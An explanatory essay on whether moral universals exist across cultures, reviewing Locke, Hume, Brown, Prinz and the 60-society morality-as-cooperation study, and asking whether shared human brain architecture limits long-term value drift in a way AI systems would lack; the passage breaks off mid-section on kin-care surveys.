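# Moral universals across cultures and how far human values can vary

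## What does the argument from shared morals claim?

A moral universal is a moral value or rule found in every society for which there is adequate evidence. The usual candidates include helping one's kin, returning favours and respecting other people's possessions. Philosophers have disputed since at least the seventeenth century whether any exist, and anthropologists and psychologists have since searched for them.

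The dispute also bears on how human values might change in the future. Value drift is cumulative change in what a lineage or society values, whether or not anyone chose it. If drift has no limits, people ten thousand years from now might care about nothing that people care about today. The argument from shared morals is a reason to doubt that drift is unlimited. According to the argument, societies with very different histories agree on some values because all humans inherit the same kind of brain, so anyone who continues to inherit that brain should continue to hold roughly those values. The brain would then be an anchor, keeping later values close to earlier ones while other things change. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have no such brain and would lack that anchor.

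### Values, norms, motives and behaviour

A value is something that a person or group treats as worth pursuing or protecting for its own sake. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022), whose theory distinguishes ten basic human values, notes that values apply across many actions and situations, and that each person ranks them, so most choices involve a trade-off between several. A norm is narrower. It is a rule of conduct that a group expects its members to follow and enforces by approval or punishment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, punishment can range from gossip and disapproving body language to ostracism and violence. A motive is an inner push towards or away from an action, and people can have one without thinking the action good. Behaviour is what people do.

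Agreement on one of these does not guarantee agreement on another. In *No Innate Practical Principles*, a chapter of his 1690 *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, the English philosopher John Locke imagined asking several people why a man must keep his word. A Christian answers that God requires it. A follower of Thomas Hobbes answers that the public requires it and that the state will punish anyone who breaks it. An ancient philosopher would have answered that breaking one's word is dishonourable. All three accept the same norm, but each bases it on a different value.

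People who share a value can also act in opposite ways. In *A Dialogue* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume discussed the Athenian custom of abandoning unwanted newborns. He wrote that a father who did this would say he loved the child and thought the poverty it would inherit a greater evil than death. If the father is sincere, he shares a value with parents who would never abandon a child.

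People can also share a motive without sharing a norm. Most people everywhere avoid sex with their immediate family, but *Is Morality Innate?*, by the philosopher Jesse Prinz, cites a large survey in which only 44% of cultures had a taboo against it. Prinz argues that people need no rule against what already repels them, just as they need no moral rule against eating rotten food. Even a mental capacity that everyone has may not show in a group's behaviour. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the Northern Aché of Paraguay seem to have lost their lullabies after a series of population collapses, but the psychological capacity to sing and respond to lullabies still seems to be universal.

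The argument from shared morals is about values, but much of the evidence is about behavior and stated rules. Ethnographers, the anthropologists who live among a people and describe its way of life, mostly record what people do and which rules they state. Inferring values from these records can overstate or understate how much cultures' values have in common.

### Kinds of universal

The anthropologist Donald Brown (2004), in *Human universals, human nature & human culture*, sorts universals partly by how strict they are. An absolute universal, such as grammar, occurs among all peoples on record. A near universal has a few known or probable exceptions. Making fire is one, since reliable accounts describe a handful of peoples who kept and used fire but could not start one. A conditional universal is a trait that appears wherever a certain condition holds. In Brown's example, if a culture prefers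 one hand for greetings or for taking oaths, it prefers the right. He compares conditional universals to calluses, which not everybody has but which enough friction will produce.

Conditional universals complicate any forecast. A value might appear in every known society only because some condition has always held, such as the long dependence of infants on adults. If that condition ended, the value could disappear too, even though the underlying rule still held. One prominent theory of morality has this form. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, a study of 60 societies, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) defend "morality-as-cooperation", the theory that moral rules are solutions to recurrent problems of cooperation. They predict that people in all cultures will approve of the solutions to the extent that the problems are universal.

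Brown also describes a "universal pool", a limited set of options from which each society takes some. Speech sounds work roughly this way, since each language uses a selection from a finite set. If values worked the same way, they could have limits even if no single value were universal.

### From Locke to Prinz

Locke was arguing against the belief that nature or God had stamped moral principles on every mind at birth. He wrote that anyone who studies the history of mankind will find that almost every moral rule has been slighted or condemned by some whole society. He made an exception for rules "absolutely necessary to hold society together", but added that societies commonly neglect even these in dealing with one another. Curry and colleagues quote the passage as a classic denial of moral universals but leave out the exception, even though it covers much the same rules that they went looking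 for.

Locke thought moral truths were as certain as the theorem that a triangle's angles add up to two right angles, though harder to see, so he was not a relativist. Where people did agree on moral rules, he attributed it to the rules' usefulness, since everyone recommends rules they expect to gain from if people follow them. He granted that all people desire happiness and are averse to misery, but he classed these as inclinations of appetite, not moral principles. In the terms set out above, Locke accepted universal motives but denied that any universal norm is inborn.

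Hume's *Dialogue* opens with a traveller named Palamedes describing a country called Fourli, whose most admired citizen has married his sister, killed his own child and helped to stab a benefactor to death. Fourli is ancient Athens in disguise, with the murder of Caesar added. Palamedes concludes that fashion, custom and law are the chief foundation of moral judgment. The narrator replies that the Rhine flows north and the Rhone south, though both rise in the same mountain and are moved by the same gravity, because the ground slopes in different directions. On this account, people everywhere praise qualities that are useful or agreeable to their possessor or to others, and circumstances determine which qualities those are. For example, a nation at war prizes courage above gentleness.

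Locke took the Greeks' and Romans' lack of remorse about abandoning infants as proof that parents have no inborn rule to preserve their children, while Hume attributed the same practice to parental love. More reports of abandoned infants could not settle the matter, since the two disagree about what the parents felt and how general a principle can be and still count as shared. Critics of relativism still use Hume's approach. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that much moral diversity comes from different religious and metaphysical beliefs, or from applying the same values under different conditions.

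Hume admitted a limit. Palamedes objects that people have taken both Diogenes, who lived by pride and shameless independence, and the devout, self-punishing Pascal as models. The narrator answers that an experiment that succeeds in air may fail in a vacuum. Similarly, when people leave ordinary life for "artificial lives" governed by philosophy or religion, nobody can predict what they will approve.

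In the twentieth century, anthropologists became the main advocates of the case for variety. Their work gave moral relativism its main impetus, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Relativism*. The best-known document in that case is the American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947), sent to the United Nations commission that was drafting a declaration of rights. Melville Herskovits, who wrote it, held that standards and values are relative to the culture they come from. His purpose was largely political, as he feared that a declaration built on Western values would serve the colonial powers. Yet he also wrote that all societies have ideas of right and wrong, and he complained that Westerners had consistently overlooked a "hard core of similarities between cultures". The association later explained, in its *2020 Statement on Anthropology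 and Human Rights*, that Herskovits had written in a personal capacity, though the text came to be treated as something like an official position. The association's members voted in 1999 for a declaration that supports human rights.

Brown was a typical relativist before he came to accept universals. In the Literary Universals Project's *Human Universals (1991)* (2017), a retrospective essay on his 1991 book, he recalled betting against a colleague's claims about universal sex differences in sexual behaviour, and losing. By then, in his view, new fieldwork had also overturned several famous reports of exotic difference, including Benjamin Lee Whorf's claim that the Hopi lacked a sense of time. The book proposed hundreds of universals, in a list that Steven Pinker reprinted in *The Blank Slate* as Brown's *Human Universals* (2002). Many entries, such as antonyms, baby talk and beliefs about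 disease, have no moral content, but others do, including reciprocity, generosity, empathy, hospitality and property.

Curry and colleagues object that Brown's book contains no data on the moral claims in its list and that no such data existed, so readers should treat the claims as "hypotheses awaiting evidence". Brown comes close to conceding this in his 2004 essay, where he wrote that most of the sampling behind claims of universality had not been rigorous, and that confidence in particular claims should therefore vary.

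Prinz goes further, concluding in a 2007 book that if substantive universal moral rules exist, nobody has yet identified them. *Is Morality Innate?* examines the most likely candidates in turn. Societies that forbid some harm also permit a great deal of it in war, punishment and painful initiations. Among the Ilongot of the Philippines, a boy did not count as a man until he had beheaded an innocent person from the next village. A ban on harm with enough exceptions to fit all these practices amounts to "do no harm without a reason", and a rule of that form could apply to any act.

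How much people share varies across cultures. In the ultimatum game, one player offers another part of a sum of money, and both get nothing if the second player refuses. Western players offer about 45% on average, while the Machiguenga of Peru offered 26%. About a fifth of the world's couples are cousins, so any shared prohibition on incest can cover only closer relatives. Prinz thinks the aversion to incest with those relatives came first and cultures added the rule. He concludes that each obvious candidate for an innate, universal moral rule is either not universal, not innate or not essentially moral, but he does not claim to have proved that no such rules exist.

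### The argument in five steps

With these distinctions in hand, the argument goes as follows.

1. Societies with very different histories share some values.
2. A common evolved architecture explains this. The term covers the brain systems, drives and learning biases that humans share by genetic inheritance.
3. Human descendants would keep enough of that architecture. These are future minds that come from humans by reproduction, biological modification or the copying of brains.
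4. So their values would stay within limits.
5. AI systems lack the architecture, so their values need not stay within those limits.

Brown comes close to stating the first two steps. He reasoned that whatever is constant across all human societies must come from something that goes with people wherever they go, and that human nature certainly does. The other steps are a reconstruction of what someone would need to add to get from a finding about known societies to a forecast about descendants and a contrast with AI.

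Cross-cultural records are the evidence for shared values. A good sample covers societies that differ in as many relevant ways as possible and have had little chance to copy one another. The standard collections, of 186 and 60 societies, only partly do this. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, their societies are not fully independent, and the collections leave out much human diversity. Brown thinks even two societies can be suggestive if they are different enough. He points to film shot in the 1930s by Australian prospectors, the first outsiders to enter a New Guinea highland valley, and to how much the two groups had in common. One well-documented society that despised a value would refute the claim that approval of it is an absolute universal, but a gap in the record would not. The value also has to be specific enough to rule something out, or Prinz's complaint about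 the harm rule applies.

Explaining the agreement by biological inheritance takes a different kind of evidence, because societies might also agree if they face similar problems, borrow from each other or descend from the same earlier society. It would help to know whether a value appears in children before anyone could have taught it, and whether it fades where the problem it solves is absent. The inherited trait need not have evolved for morality. Prinz demands proof of a faculty that did from anyone who calls morality innate, but an inherited fondness for company could keep values stable whatever it evolved for. He allows that people may be biologically prone to care about each other.

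Evidence about what human descendants would keep has to be indirect, because they do not exist yet. It would include findings about which brain systems support which values, and about which changes people would choose to make to themselves or their children. Prinz cites Robert Blair's finding that psychopaths, who have a severe deficit in negative emotions, fail to distinguish moral rules from conventions. This suggests that moral judgment could depend on particular emotional systems. Whether descendants keep "enough" for the third step to hold would then depend on whether those systems survive.

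The claim about limits raises a separate difficulty, because the same genes can produce different traits in different surroundings. Biologists call the range of possible results a reaction norm. Brown notes that modern surroundings differ greatly from those in which the human mind evolved, and he compares some modern behaviour, such as widespread obesity, to the odd behaviour of animals in zoos. The history of values is the obvious evidence, since it includes large changes in surroundings among people with much the same inherited brain. The width of the limits matters as much as their existence, because limits wide enough to allow both Ilongot headhunting and its prohibition would reassure few people about the future.

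The last step claims only that an AI system without the human architecture lacks one anchor. Its values could still fall within the human range, because something else, such as training on human writing, might keep them there. Comparisons between the values of AI systems and those of people would provide evidence on this, especially if they showed whether any resemblance persists when the training or the circumstances change.

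## Which moral rules turn up in every society studied?

The most direct evidence that societies with very different histories share some values comes from a study of 60 societies by Curry and colleagues. Their list of proposed universals was shorter than Brown's and derived from a theory, morality-as-cooperation. They looked for societies that reject anything on the list and found none. A World Economic Forum (2019) article about the study included the line "Everyone everywhere shares a common moral code", which is a stronger claim than the data support.

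### Seven problems and seven rules

Morality-as-cooperation draws on game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's outcome depends on what the others do. In a zero-sum game, one player gains only what another loses, while in a non-zero-sum game all players can gain or all can lose. Curry and colleagues argue that morality is the collection of solutions that natural selection, and later human ingenuity, produced for securing these joint gains. Because there are several problems of cooperation, they expect several kinds of moral rule.

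Helping relatives can spread by natural selection because relatives share genes, so the prediction is that people everywhere will approve of caring for family. Coordination is a problem when people would all gain from acting together but have to settle on the same plan. The predicted rule is loyalty to the group, including its customs. Exchange is a problem because someone can accept a favour and never return it. The predicted rule is reciprocity, which includes repaying debts, showing gratitude and taking revenge.

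The other four rules apply when people want the same food, land or mate and a fight would harm both sides. Rivals can avoid the fight by showing how formidable they are, so that the weaker can back down unhurt. Curry and colleagues derive approval of bravery (a "hawkish" display) and of deference to superiors (a "dovish" one) from this. Rivals can also divide what they want, if it can be split, which gives a rule of fairness. Or they can leave it with whoever had it first, which gives a rule of respect for property.

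*Morality as cooperation*, an earlier chapter by Curry, opens with everyday cases. In one, someone borrows £10 from a wealthy friend, who forgets about it. Whether to repay the money is a question of exchange. In another, two friends are out walking when one spots a £20 note on the ground. Whether to share it is a question of division.

The property rule shows how the derivation works. Suppose two people want a fruit tree that is worth 4 to either of them. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning the tree or suffering an injury worth −6, so each can expect (4 − 6)/2 = −1. If one fights and the other yields, the fighter gets 4 and the other gets nothing. If both yield, they share the tree and get 2 each. This is the Hawk-Dove game, also called Chicken. Curry's doctoral thesis, *Morality as Natural History*, includes it among the non-zero-sum games.

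| Payoff to someone who | if the other fights | if the other yields |
|---|---|---|
| fights | −1 | 4 |
| yields | 0 | 2 |

If everyone yielded, everyone would get 2. But a person who fought among yielders would get 4, so fighting would spread until two thirds of people fought and both choices averaged only 2/3. Suppose people instead follow the rule that whoever reached the tree first fights for it and whoever came later yields. Someone who is first half the time then averages 2, getting 4 when first and 0 when second, and nobody gets hurt. A person who always fights gets 4 when first and −1 when second, an average of 1.5, and a person who always yields averages 1. Both do worse than 2, so the rule is stable once most people follow it.

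The same calculation supports the opposite rule, under which the first arrival gives up the tree to the latecomer. So the game explains why a group might settle on a convention, but not why the convention favours the possessor. The payoffs also don't show that anyone would think it wrong to break the rule. According to *A morality evolutionary game theory can model* (2026), whether such a model represents morality often depends on the modeller's interpretation. To connect the games with morality, Curry and colleagues needed evidence about what people call good and bad.

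### The record of 60 societies

Curry and colleagues took their evidence from the Human Relations Area Files, a digital archive of ethnographies whose paragraphs professional anthropologists have indexed by subject. They used a standard random sample of 60 societies from six regions of the world. To qualify, a society needs at least 1,200 pages of reliable material and a trained ethnographer who lived there for more than a year and knew the language. The researchers collected paragraphs indexed under ethics or norms and found others by keyword search, for a total of 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources published between 1704 and 2009.

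Coders then decided, for each paragraph and each of the seven behaviours, whether the people described regarded the behaviour as morally good or bad, which the researchers call its moral valence. Only 761 paragraphs contained this information. They yielded 962 observations, because one paragraph can cover several behaviours. In 961 of them, the people described regarded the behaviour as morally good.

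| Rule | Approving paragraphs | Societies (of 60) | Share of societies | Initial agreement between coders (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect property | 218 | 54 | 90% | 0.75 |
| Help kin | 214 | 47 | 78% | 0.52 |
| Help your group | 127 | 44 | 73% | 0.47 |
| Reciprocate | 151 | 43 | 72% | 0.66 |
| Respect superiors | 133 | 35 | 58% | 0.56 |
| Be brave | 101 | 32 | 53% | 0.65 |
| Divide disputed resources | 17 | 9 | 15% | 0.14 |

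The one negative observation comes from an ethnographer who wrote that the Chuuk of Micronesia admired open theft because it showed dominance and a lack of fear. Seven other paragraphs describe the Chuuk approving of respect for property, so Curry and colleagues did not class them as a dissenting society.

No rule turned up in every society, though respect for property came closest. Curry and colleagues' coders found an average of 4.4 of the seven rules per society, and as few as one. Gaps in the record probably explain much of the shortfall. The coders found more rules in societies for which the archive held more paragraphs (a correlation of 0.43), so a society with no recorded rule of fairness may well have one. The rules appeared about equally often in all regions. Wherever the record showed a moral attitude to behaviour that one of the rules calls for, the attitude was favourable.

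### How the coding could miss dissent

The coding instructions made moral approval easy to find. A behaviour counted as good if the text called it a duty or a virtue, or merely mentioned "property rights" or "family loyalty". An ethnographer who used the phrase "property rights" only to explain who owned which field would have been counted as reporting moral approval. The keyword searches may also have favoured evidence of approval. The search terms listed in the supplement by Curry and colleagues include "courage", "hero" and "coward" for bravery, and "solidarity" and "betray" for group loyalty. Writers tend to use such words when they already consider the behaviour admirable or its opposite shameful. The bravery search might therefore have missed a people who thought little of courage, although they could still have appeared in the paragraphs indexed under ethics.

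Some of the categories are broad enough to include opposite practices. Under reciprocity, the codebook of Curry and colleagues lists both seeking revenge for an injury and forgiving people who apologise, so a society that prizes vendettas and one that prizes reconciliation can both count as approving. Societies do differ on revenge, which 48 of 80 cultures prescribe in an older data set that Curry and colleagues cite. Group loyalty includes adopting local conventions, whatever they are. The property rule forbids stealing "from your group at least", so raiding another tribe does not break it. Prinz objects that the harm rule, with enough exceptions, is compatible with any act, and his objection partly applies here. But a society that admired people for neglecting their children or robbing their fellow villagers would still have counted against the seven rules.

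Agreement between the coders was only moderate. Two of the authors coded all 3,460 paragraphs and settled their differences. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that had seemed relevant and agreed with them on 8,704 of 9,982 decisions, or 87%. But most paragraphs contain nothing about most of the behaviours, so on these figures two coders would agree about 70% of the time by chance. Kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible improvement over chance the coders achieved, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Overall it was 0.58. Since the third coder saw only the paragraphs the authors had picked out, nobody checked whether an outsider would have found dissent in the other 2,034.

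The coders agreed least about fairness (kappa = 0.14). The third coder had counted general praise for sharing, which was common, while the authors wanted only cases in which dividing something settled or prevented a dispute. After discussion, all three adopted the narrower reading, which left 17 paragraphs. Fairness looks rare largely because of that definition. These disagreements matter less for the main result, because the coders differed only over whether a paragraph showed approval at all, and none saw disapproval where another saw approval.

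A more serious difficulty is deciding what would count as a counterexample. Curry and colleagues predict that people will condemn a cooperative act only when it comes at the expense of some larger form of cooperation, as when thieves help one another rob a bank. Any theory with several moral rules has to allow for conflicts between them, but this also lets Curry and colleagues account for almost any report that seems to contradict their theory. They say that in the Chuuk case, respect for property gave way to respect for a hawkish trait, though they grant that the trait is not explicitly bravery. Testing the prediction would require a way to measure which of two forms of cooperation is larger without looking at which one people approve of, and the study has no such measure.

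The study also did not measure how strongly people held the rules or how they ranked them. The authors had the impression that rankings varied. Some societies seemed to put family above group, while others did the reverse. In some, revenge was an overwhelming obligation, while in others keeping the group united came first. Two societies could therefore share all seven rules and still disagree about whether to hand over a brother who has killed a neighbour.

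### A machine reading of 256 societies

Coding by hand is slow, so Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, used software to cover the whole archive. For each rule, they compiled a list of words and phrases suggested by themselves and five colleagues, expanded it with a lexical database, and deleted irrelevant entries. The family list includes "clan" and "supermom", and the fairness list includes "split the difference". The software calculated the percentage of words in each paragraph that came from each list. It processed 9,653 paragraphs indexed under ethics, about the original 60 societies and 196 others.

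The differences between regions were statistically significant but small. Words for heroism, which in this study covers generosity as well as bravery, made up 0.91% of the text on European societies and 0.27% of the text on North American ones. Words for deference ranged from 0.13% in South America to 0.38% in Oceania. For every rule, region accounted for less than 6% of the variation between paragraphs. How societies made a living accounted for even less of the variation, although heroism words made up 0.78% of the text on pastoralists and 0.34% of the text on people who combine herding with farming. Curry's theory implies that societies will stress whichever kinds of cooperation their circumstances reward, but the study did not test whether this explains the differences.

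The comparison with the earlier hand coding went less well. The software matched the human coding about 80% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only between 0.08 and 0.25. For example, human coders had found the family rule in 138 of 2,436 paragraphs. The software flagged 579, only 110 of them correctly. A program that never flagged anything would have matched the human coding for this rule 94% of the time. The software also found fairness in 58% of the societies in the original sample, while the human coders had found it in 15%.

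Alfano and colleagues reply that the software overcounts by roughly the same amount everywhere. They infer from the similar scores of the two groups of societies that the rules are about equally common in both. This inference is reasonable if the errors are similar, but nobody has hand-coded the new societies to check. A more serious limitation is that word counts cannot separate approval from disapproval. A passage condemning people who help their families would score the same as one praising such people. Alfano and colleagues think this is probably a minor problem because 99.9% of the earlier observations were positive. That reasoning relies on the earlier result, so the larger study cannot independently confirm it. The larger study does show that ethnographers of many societies discuss these subjects when they write about ethics.

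A few of the passages the authors read themselves look like counterexamples. One ethnographer wrote that the !Kung San of Botswana, whose heroes are healers, do not value fighting and have no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity. One writer reports that the Navajo must repay every debt, but another reports that they have no concept of a moral obligation to reciprocate. Pashtun adults encourage children to steal, and the Sarakatsani, herders in Greece, admire an animal thief who escapes capture.

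Alfano and colleagues interpret these cases as competition between the rules rather than rejection of any of them. This interpretation fits the thefts fairly well, because the ethnographers say that people admire the thieves' courage and skill. It fits the !Kung less well, because they seem indifferent to bravery in combat, and Curry and colleagues had reported no cases of explicit indifference among their 60 societies. The !Kung may admire other kinds of courage, such as bearing pain.

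Better software might eventually read such passages in context. Alfano and colleagues began their study in 2020, before ChatGPT was released, and recommend that future work use language models. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) compared models' annotations with human ones on texts from the same archive, and its results suggest that the models then available were not yet reliable for this kind of work.

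### What people list when asked

Purzycki, Pisor and colleagues (2018), in *The Cognitive and Cultural Foundations of Moral Behavior*, asked people directly about their morals instead of relying on ethnographers' descriptions. More than 600 people at eight field sites listed up to five behaviours that make someone a good person and up to five that make someone a bad one. The participants included Hadza foragers in Tanzania, villagers on the island of Tanna in Vanuatu and city dwellers in Russia's Tyva Republic. They could answer in their own terms, and the method worked even in languages with no word for "moral".

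The researchers scored each answer by its place in the list. In a list of n answers, the one in place k scores (n + 1 − k)/n, so the second of four scores 0.75. They then averaged each answer's score over everyone, counting zero for people who did not mention it. Leaving aside vague answers such as having a good heart, the highest-scoring answers on the good list were generosity (0.18), helpfulness (0.17), honesty (0.14) and respect (0.13). The highest on the bad list were theft (0.26), dishonesty (0.16), violence (0.15) and the use of drugs or alcohol (0.12).

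Some of these results support morality-as-cooperation. Theft was the leading answer to what makes someone a bad person at four of the eight sites, and it scored above 0.10 at three more. Generosity and sharing, which the coders of the 60-society study had set aside as too general to count as fairness, were the leading specific answers to what makes someone a good person. But neither bravery nor care for family reached 0.10 in the combined lists, and Purzycki and colleagues could not clearly place honesty, kindness, violence or drug use under any of the seven rules. People who leave a rule out of a list of five may take it for granted rather than reject it.

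The lists also differed from place to place. Excluding the vague answers, the top answer for a good person was being loving among the Hadza, being hospitable in inland Tanna, speaking politely in Mauritius and going to church on the Fijian island of Yasawa. Speaking politely also ranked fairly high among the Indo-Fijians of Lovu. Purzycki and colleagues suspect a common source, since both groups descend from Indian migrants, so the eight sites may represent fewer than eight separate traditions. The most striking difference was in honesty. Among those who also took part in an experiment, 53% of people in Lovu listed it as a mark of a good person, compared with one of 76 in inland Tanna.

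The experiment tested whether what people listed was related to how they behaved. Each participant sat alone with 30 coins, a die and two cups. Before each roll, the participant silently chose a cup, and the die then determined whether the coin should go into that cup or the other one. The money in one cup went to a distant stranger, and the money in the other went to the participant or, in a second version, to someone in the local community. Participants could cheat undetected, and on average they favoured themselves and their communities. Those who had listed honesty or dishonesty were slightly more inclined to follow the rules, but religious beliefs predicted honest play better.

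### Is morality only about cooperation?

*Current Anthropology* published the 60-society study with comments from other researchers, most of whose objections concern the theory rather than the count. Paul Bloom, a psychologist, was unsure what would falsify the theory. He has utilitarian friends who deny that kinship has any special moral weight, and some communities of anarchists would reject deference to superiors, but it was unclear to him whether such cases count against it. Curry and colleagues replied that they had designed their survey to find such cases and had found none, so these views must be outliers. People who hold them may not face the problem that the rule addresses, for example because they have few family commitments. This is a fair defence of a claim about known societies, but the utilitarians and anarchists presumably have ordinary human brains, and they still came to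 reject one of the seven rules.

Bloom also asked why people think cooperation is right, rather than simply liking it as they like ice cream. Rats and dogs cooperate too, presumably without any notion of duty. Curry and colleagues answered that moral judgments feel objective because some things promote cooperation whether or not anyone likes it, and because other people require us to cooperate. This may explain the feeling in humans, but not why rats and dogs, which also depend on cooperation, seem to lack it.

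Bloom's remaining objection was that morality covers more than cooperation. He argued that people everywhere seem to care about the treatment of the dead, and that no culture is indifferent to sexual behaviour. People outraged by a man who has sex with a pig are not objecting that he cooperates badly. Hitting someone without provocation would also cause trouble anywhere. Curry and colleagues replied that whether harm is moral depends on whether it is cooperative, so people condemn assault but approve of punishment and self-defence. They proposed that sexual morals solve problems of cooperation about sex. On this view, infidelity breaks an exchange, taking another person's partner resembles theft, and bestiality is shameful because it suggests that a man cannot attract a mate.

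They offered these ideas as hypotheses for future research. They found a place for each sexual rule so easily that Bloom's worry about falsification becomes more pressing. Sexual morals also seem to vary more than the others. The supplement by Curry and colleagues summarises Weeden and Kurzban's analysis of surveys from about 90 countries. Differences between countries accounted for 9% of the variation in views on cooperative matters such as lying, and 22% of the variation in views on reproductive matters such as homosexuality.

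The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban argued that moral rules often leave people worse off. They blamed India's prohibition on killing cows for overgrazing that has starved both people and cattle. Bans on selling kidneys prevent exchanges that would benefit both sides. Most people think it wrong to kill one person to save five, even though saving five looks like the more cooperative choice. People also favour whichever version of a rule suits them. In one experiment, one player did three times as much work as another before they divided their earnings. The player who did more work thought a three-to-one split was fairer, while the other preferred equal shares.

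Curry and colleagues accepted that morals can be self-serving, rigid and sometimes destructive, but said their theory implies this. They argued that a strategy for cooperating should benefit whoever uses it, and that it will usually be a simple rule, applied without calculating consequences, which can misfire in new situations such as organ transplants. They also suggested that Hindus may see cows as family or as symbols of group identity. If people can keep following a moral rule in conditions where it does harm, then knowing which rules would help future societies cooperate is not enough to predict which ones they will have.

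The philosopher David Wong agreed that morality helps people to cooperate but thought it also gives them ideals of character and of a worthwhile life. Confucians, for example, admire rituals partly for how gracefully people perform them. Many people also regard autonomy as a moral value. Curry and colleagues replied that humans have many goals, of which only the cooperative ones are moral. This reply relies on defining morality as cooperation, and someone who thinks autonomy is a moral value has no reason to accept that definition.

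Wong also doubted that the idea of cooperation is precise enough to determine which form of it best suits a given situation. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. Xunzi, a later Confucian, held that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father when the two conflict. Each position favors one kind of cooperation over another, and Wong saw no framework that could justify a single correct answer to every such conflict. Curry and colleagues did not address this point. Wong concluded that pluralism, a middle position between extreme relativism and strict universalism, may be the most defensible reading of the evidence.

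### How much the lack of counterexamples proves

If a share p of all societies condemned one of the seven behaviours, the chance that n societies picked independently and at random would include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that keeps this chance at 5% or more is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is the 95% upper bound on the share of dissenting societies.

Respect for property has evidence from 54 societies, which puts the upper bound on the share that condemn it at 5.4%. The bound is 6.2% for helping kin (47 societies), 8.9% for bravery (32) and 28% for fairness (9). The data are therefore consistent with about one society in 20 condemning respect for property, or with more than one in four condemning the fair division of disputed goods. These figures are upper limits rather than estimates, and the general praise for sharing in the ethnographies suggests that the true figure for fairness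 is much lower.

In other respects the formula sets the bound too low, which favours the universalist. It treats societies as independent, but some share ancestors or a history of contact. If the 54 societies carried only as much information as 20 independent ones, the bound for property would rise to 14%. The formula also assumes that the coders would have recognised every dissenting society. If they would have mistaken half of them for approving ones, the bound for the full 54 would double to about 11%. The large number of approving paragraphs does not lower the bound, because more paragraphs about one society do not increase the number of societies sampled.

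These bounds cover only condemnation, so a society that was indifferent to bravery, or that approved of it but ranked it last, would not count as a dissenter. They also apply only to the kinds of society sampled, which are those that ethnographers have described in some detail. Even if all such societies agreed, the calculation could not rule out different values among people living under conditions that none of those societies has faced.

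## How universal is care for kin?

Care for relatives is a strong candidate for a value people share because they inherit the same kind of brain. Curry and colleagues found approval of it in 47 of the 60 societies they studied, and biologists can say quite exactly when natural selection would favour it.

### Hamilton's rule

The British biologist W. D. Hamilton pointed out in *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior* (1963) that a gene for helping others can spread through natural selection, even though the helper leaves fewer offspring, if the help goes to those who are likely to carry the same gene.

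Suppose a gene G makes its carrier help a relative. As a result, the carrier has c fewer offspring and the relative has b more. For simplicity, assume each individual has one copy of the gene, either G or an alternative. Relatedness, r, is the chance that the relative has the same copy as the carrier through recent shared descent. Otherwise, the relative's chance of carrying G is the same as a random member's, which is p, the share of the population with G. The relative's total chance of carrying G is r + (1 − r)p.

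The act removes c copies of G and adds b[r + (1 − r)p] copies. It also changes the total number of copies, of either kind, by b − c. G becomes more common only if its own gain exceeds a share p of that total change:

b[r + (1 − r)p] − c > p(b − c)

This simplifies to (1 − p)(rb − c) > 0, which holds whenever rb > c. This is Hamilton's rule, that a gene for helping spreads when relatedness (r) times benefit (b) exceeds cost (c). Since p drops out, the rule is the same whether the gene is rare or common.

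If a woman inherited a gene from either parent, her full brother has a 1/2 chance of having inherited the same copy, so r is 1/2 for full siblings. For a cousin, the gene must have come from the parent who links them (1/2), that parent's sibling must share it (1/2), and the sibling must have passed it on (1/2), so r is 1/8. If an act leaves the helper with one fewer child and the recipient with three more, rb is 1.5 for a sibling, so the gene spreads, but only 0.375 for a cousin, so it declines. For the gene to spread, a sibling must gain more than twice as many children as the helper loses, and a cousin more than eight times as many.

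The rule also predicts conflict between relatives. In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (1964), Hamilton concluded that siblings should take resources from each other whenever the taker can use at least half of what the other loses. He was describing model organisms whose genes strictly determine their behaviour, which is not true of humans. The rule explains how an inherited motive to help relatives could have evolved, but not how strong that motive is in people or whether they think it right to act on it.

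### How people recognise relatives

Genetic relatedness isn't directly visible, so natural selection could only produce a tendency to help individuals who show signs of being related. *Investigating the detection of parent-child relationships in early childhood* cites research in which undergraduates' answers suggested that the strongest cue for recognising a sibling was having seen one's own mother care for the baby, for example by breastfeeding. A younger child cannot have seen an older sibling nursed, so they need another cue, such as years spent in the same home. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families*, a study of households that combine children from different relationships, found that living together influenced sibling relations more than genetic relatedness did.

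Growing up together also seems to reduce later sexual attraction, although researchers dispute whether this happens only at a certain age. Luo (2011), in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, found that an age gap of less than about three years predicted stronger aversion to incest with a sister, but only among men who had not seen their mother caring for her as a newborn. This fits the idea that people rely on a shared childhood to recognize siblings when they lack that better cue.

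An adopted baby provides most of the cues that a biological child would, so a motive that evolved for kin can extend to a child who is not kin. According to *Non-kin adoption in the common vampire bat*, observers have also reported adoption of orphans in 120 other mammal species, sometimes by unrelated adults, and misdirected parental care is one possible explanation.

The human evidence is mixed, and relatedness alone does not predict who receives care. A well-known series of studies, summarised in *Adoption Does Not Increase the Risk of Mortality among Taiwanese Girls*, found that stepchildren were more likely than biological children to suffer abuse, neglect and murder. But Mattison, Seabright and colleagues (2018), in *Adopted daughters and adopted daughters-in-law in Taiwan*, found that adopted girls in historical Taiwan had lower mortality than biological daughters. Families may have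 chosen healthy girls to adopt, which would explain some of the difference. Adoptive parents also usually want the child, whereas a step-parent often acquires one along with a partner.

### Surveys in 42 countries

In *Family Matters*, Ko, Pick and colleagues asked how much people care about family compared with other social goals. Their main sample was 7,296 people in 27 countries, with an average age of 24. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed with statements about 11 motives. One statement about family was "Caring for family members is important to me", and one about seeking a partner was "I am interested in finding a new romantic/sexual partner". Only parents rated the statements about children, and only people in relationships rated those about keeping a partner.

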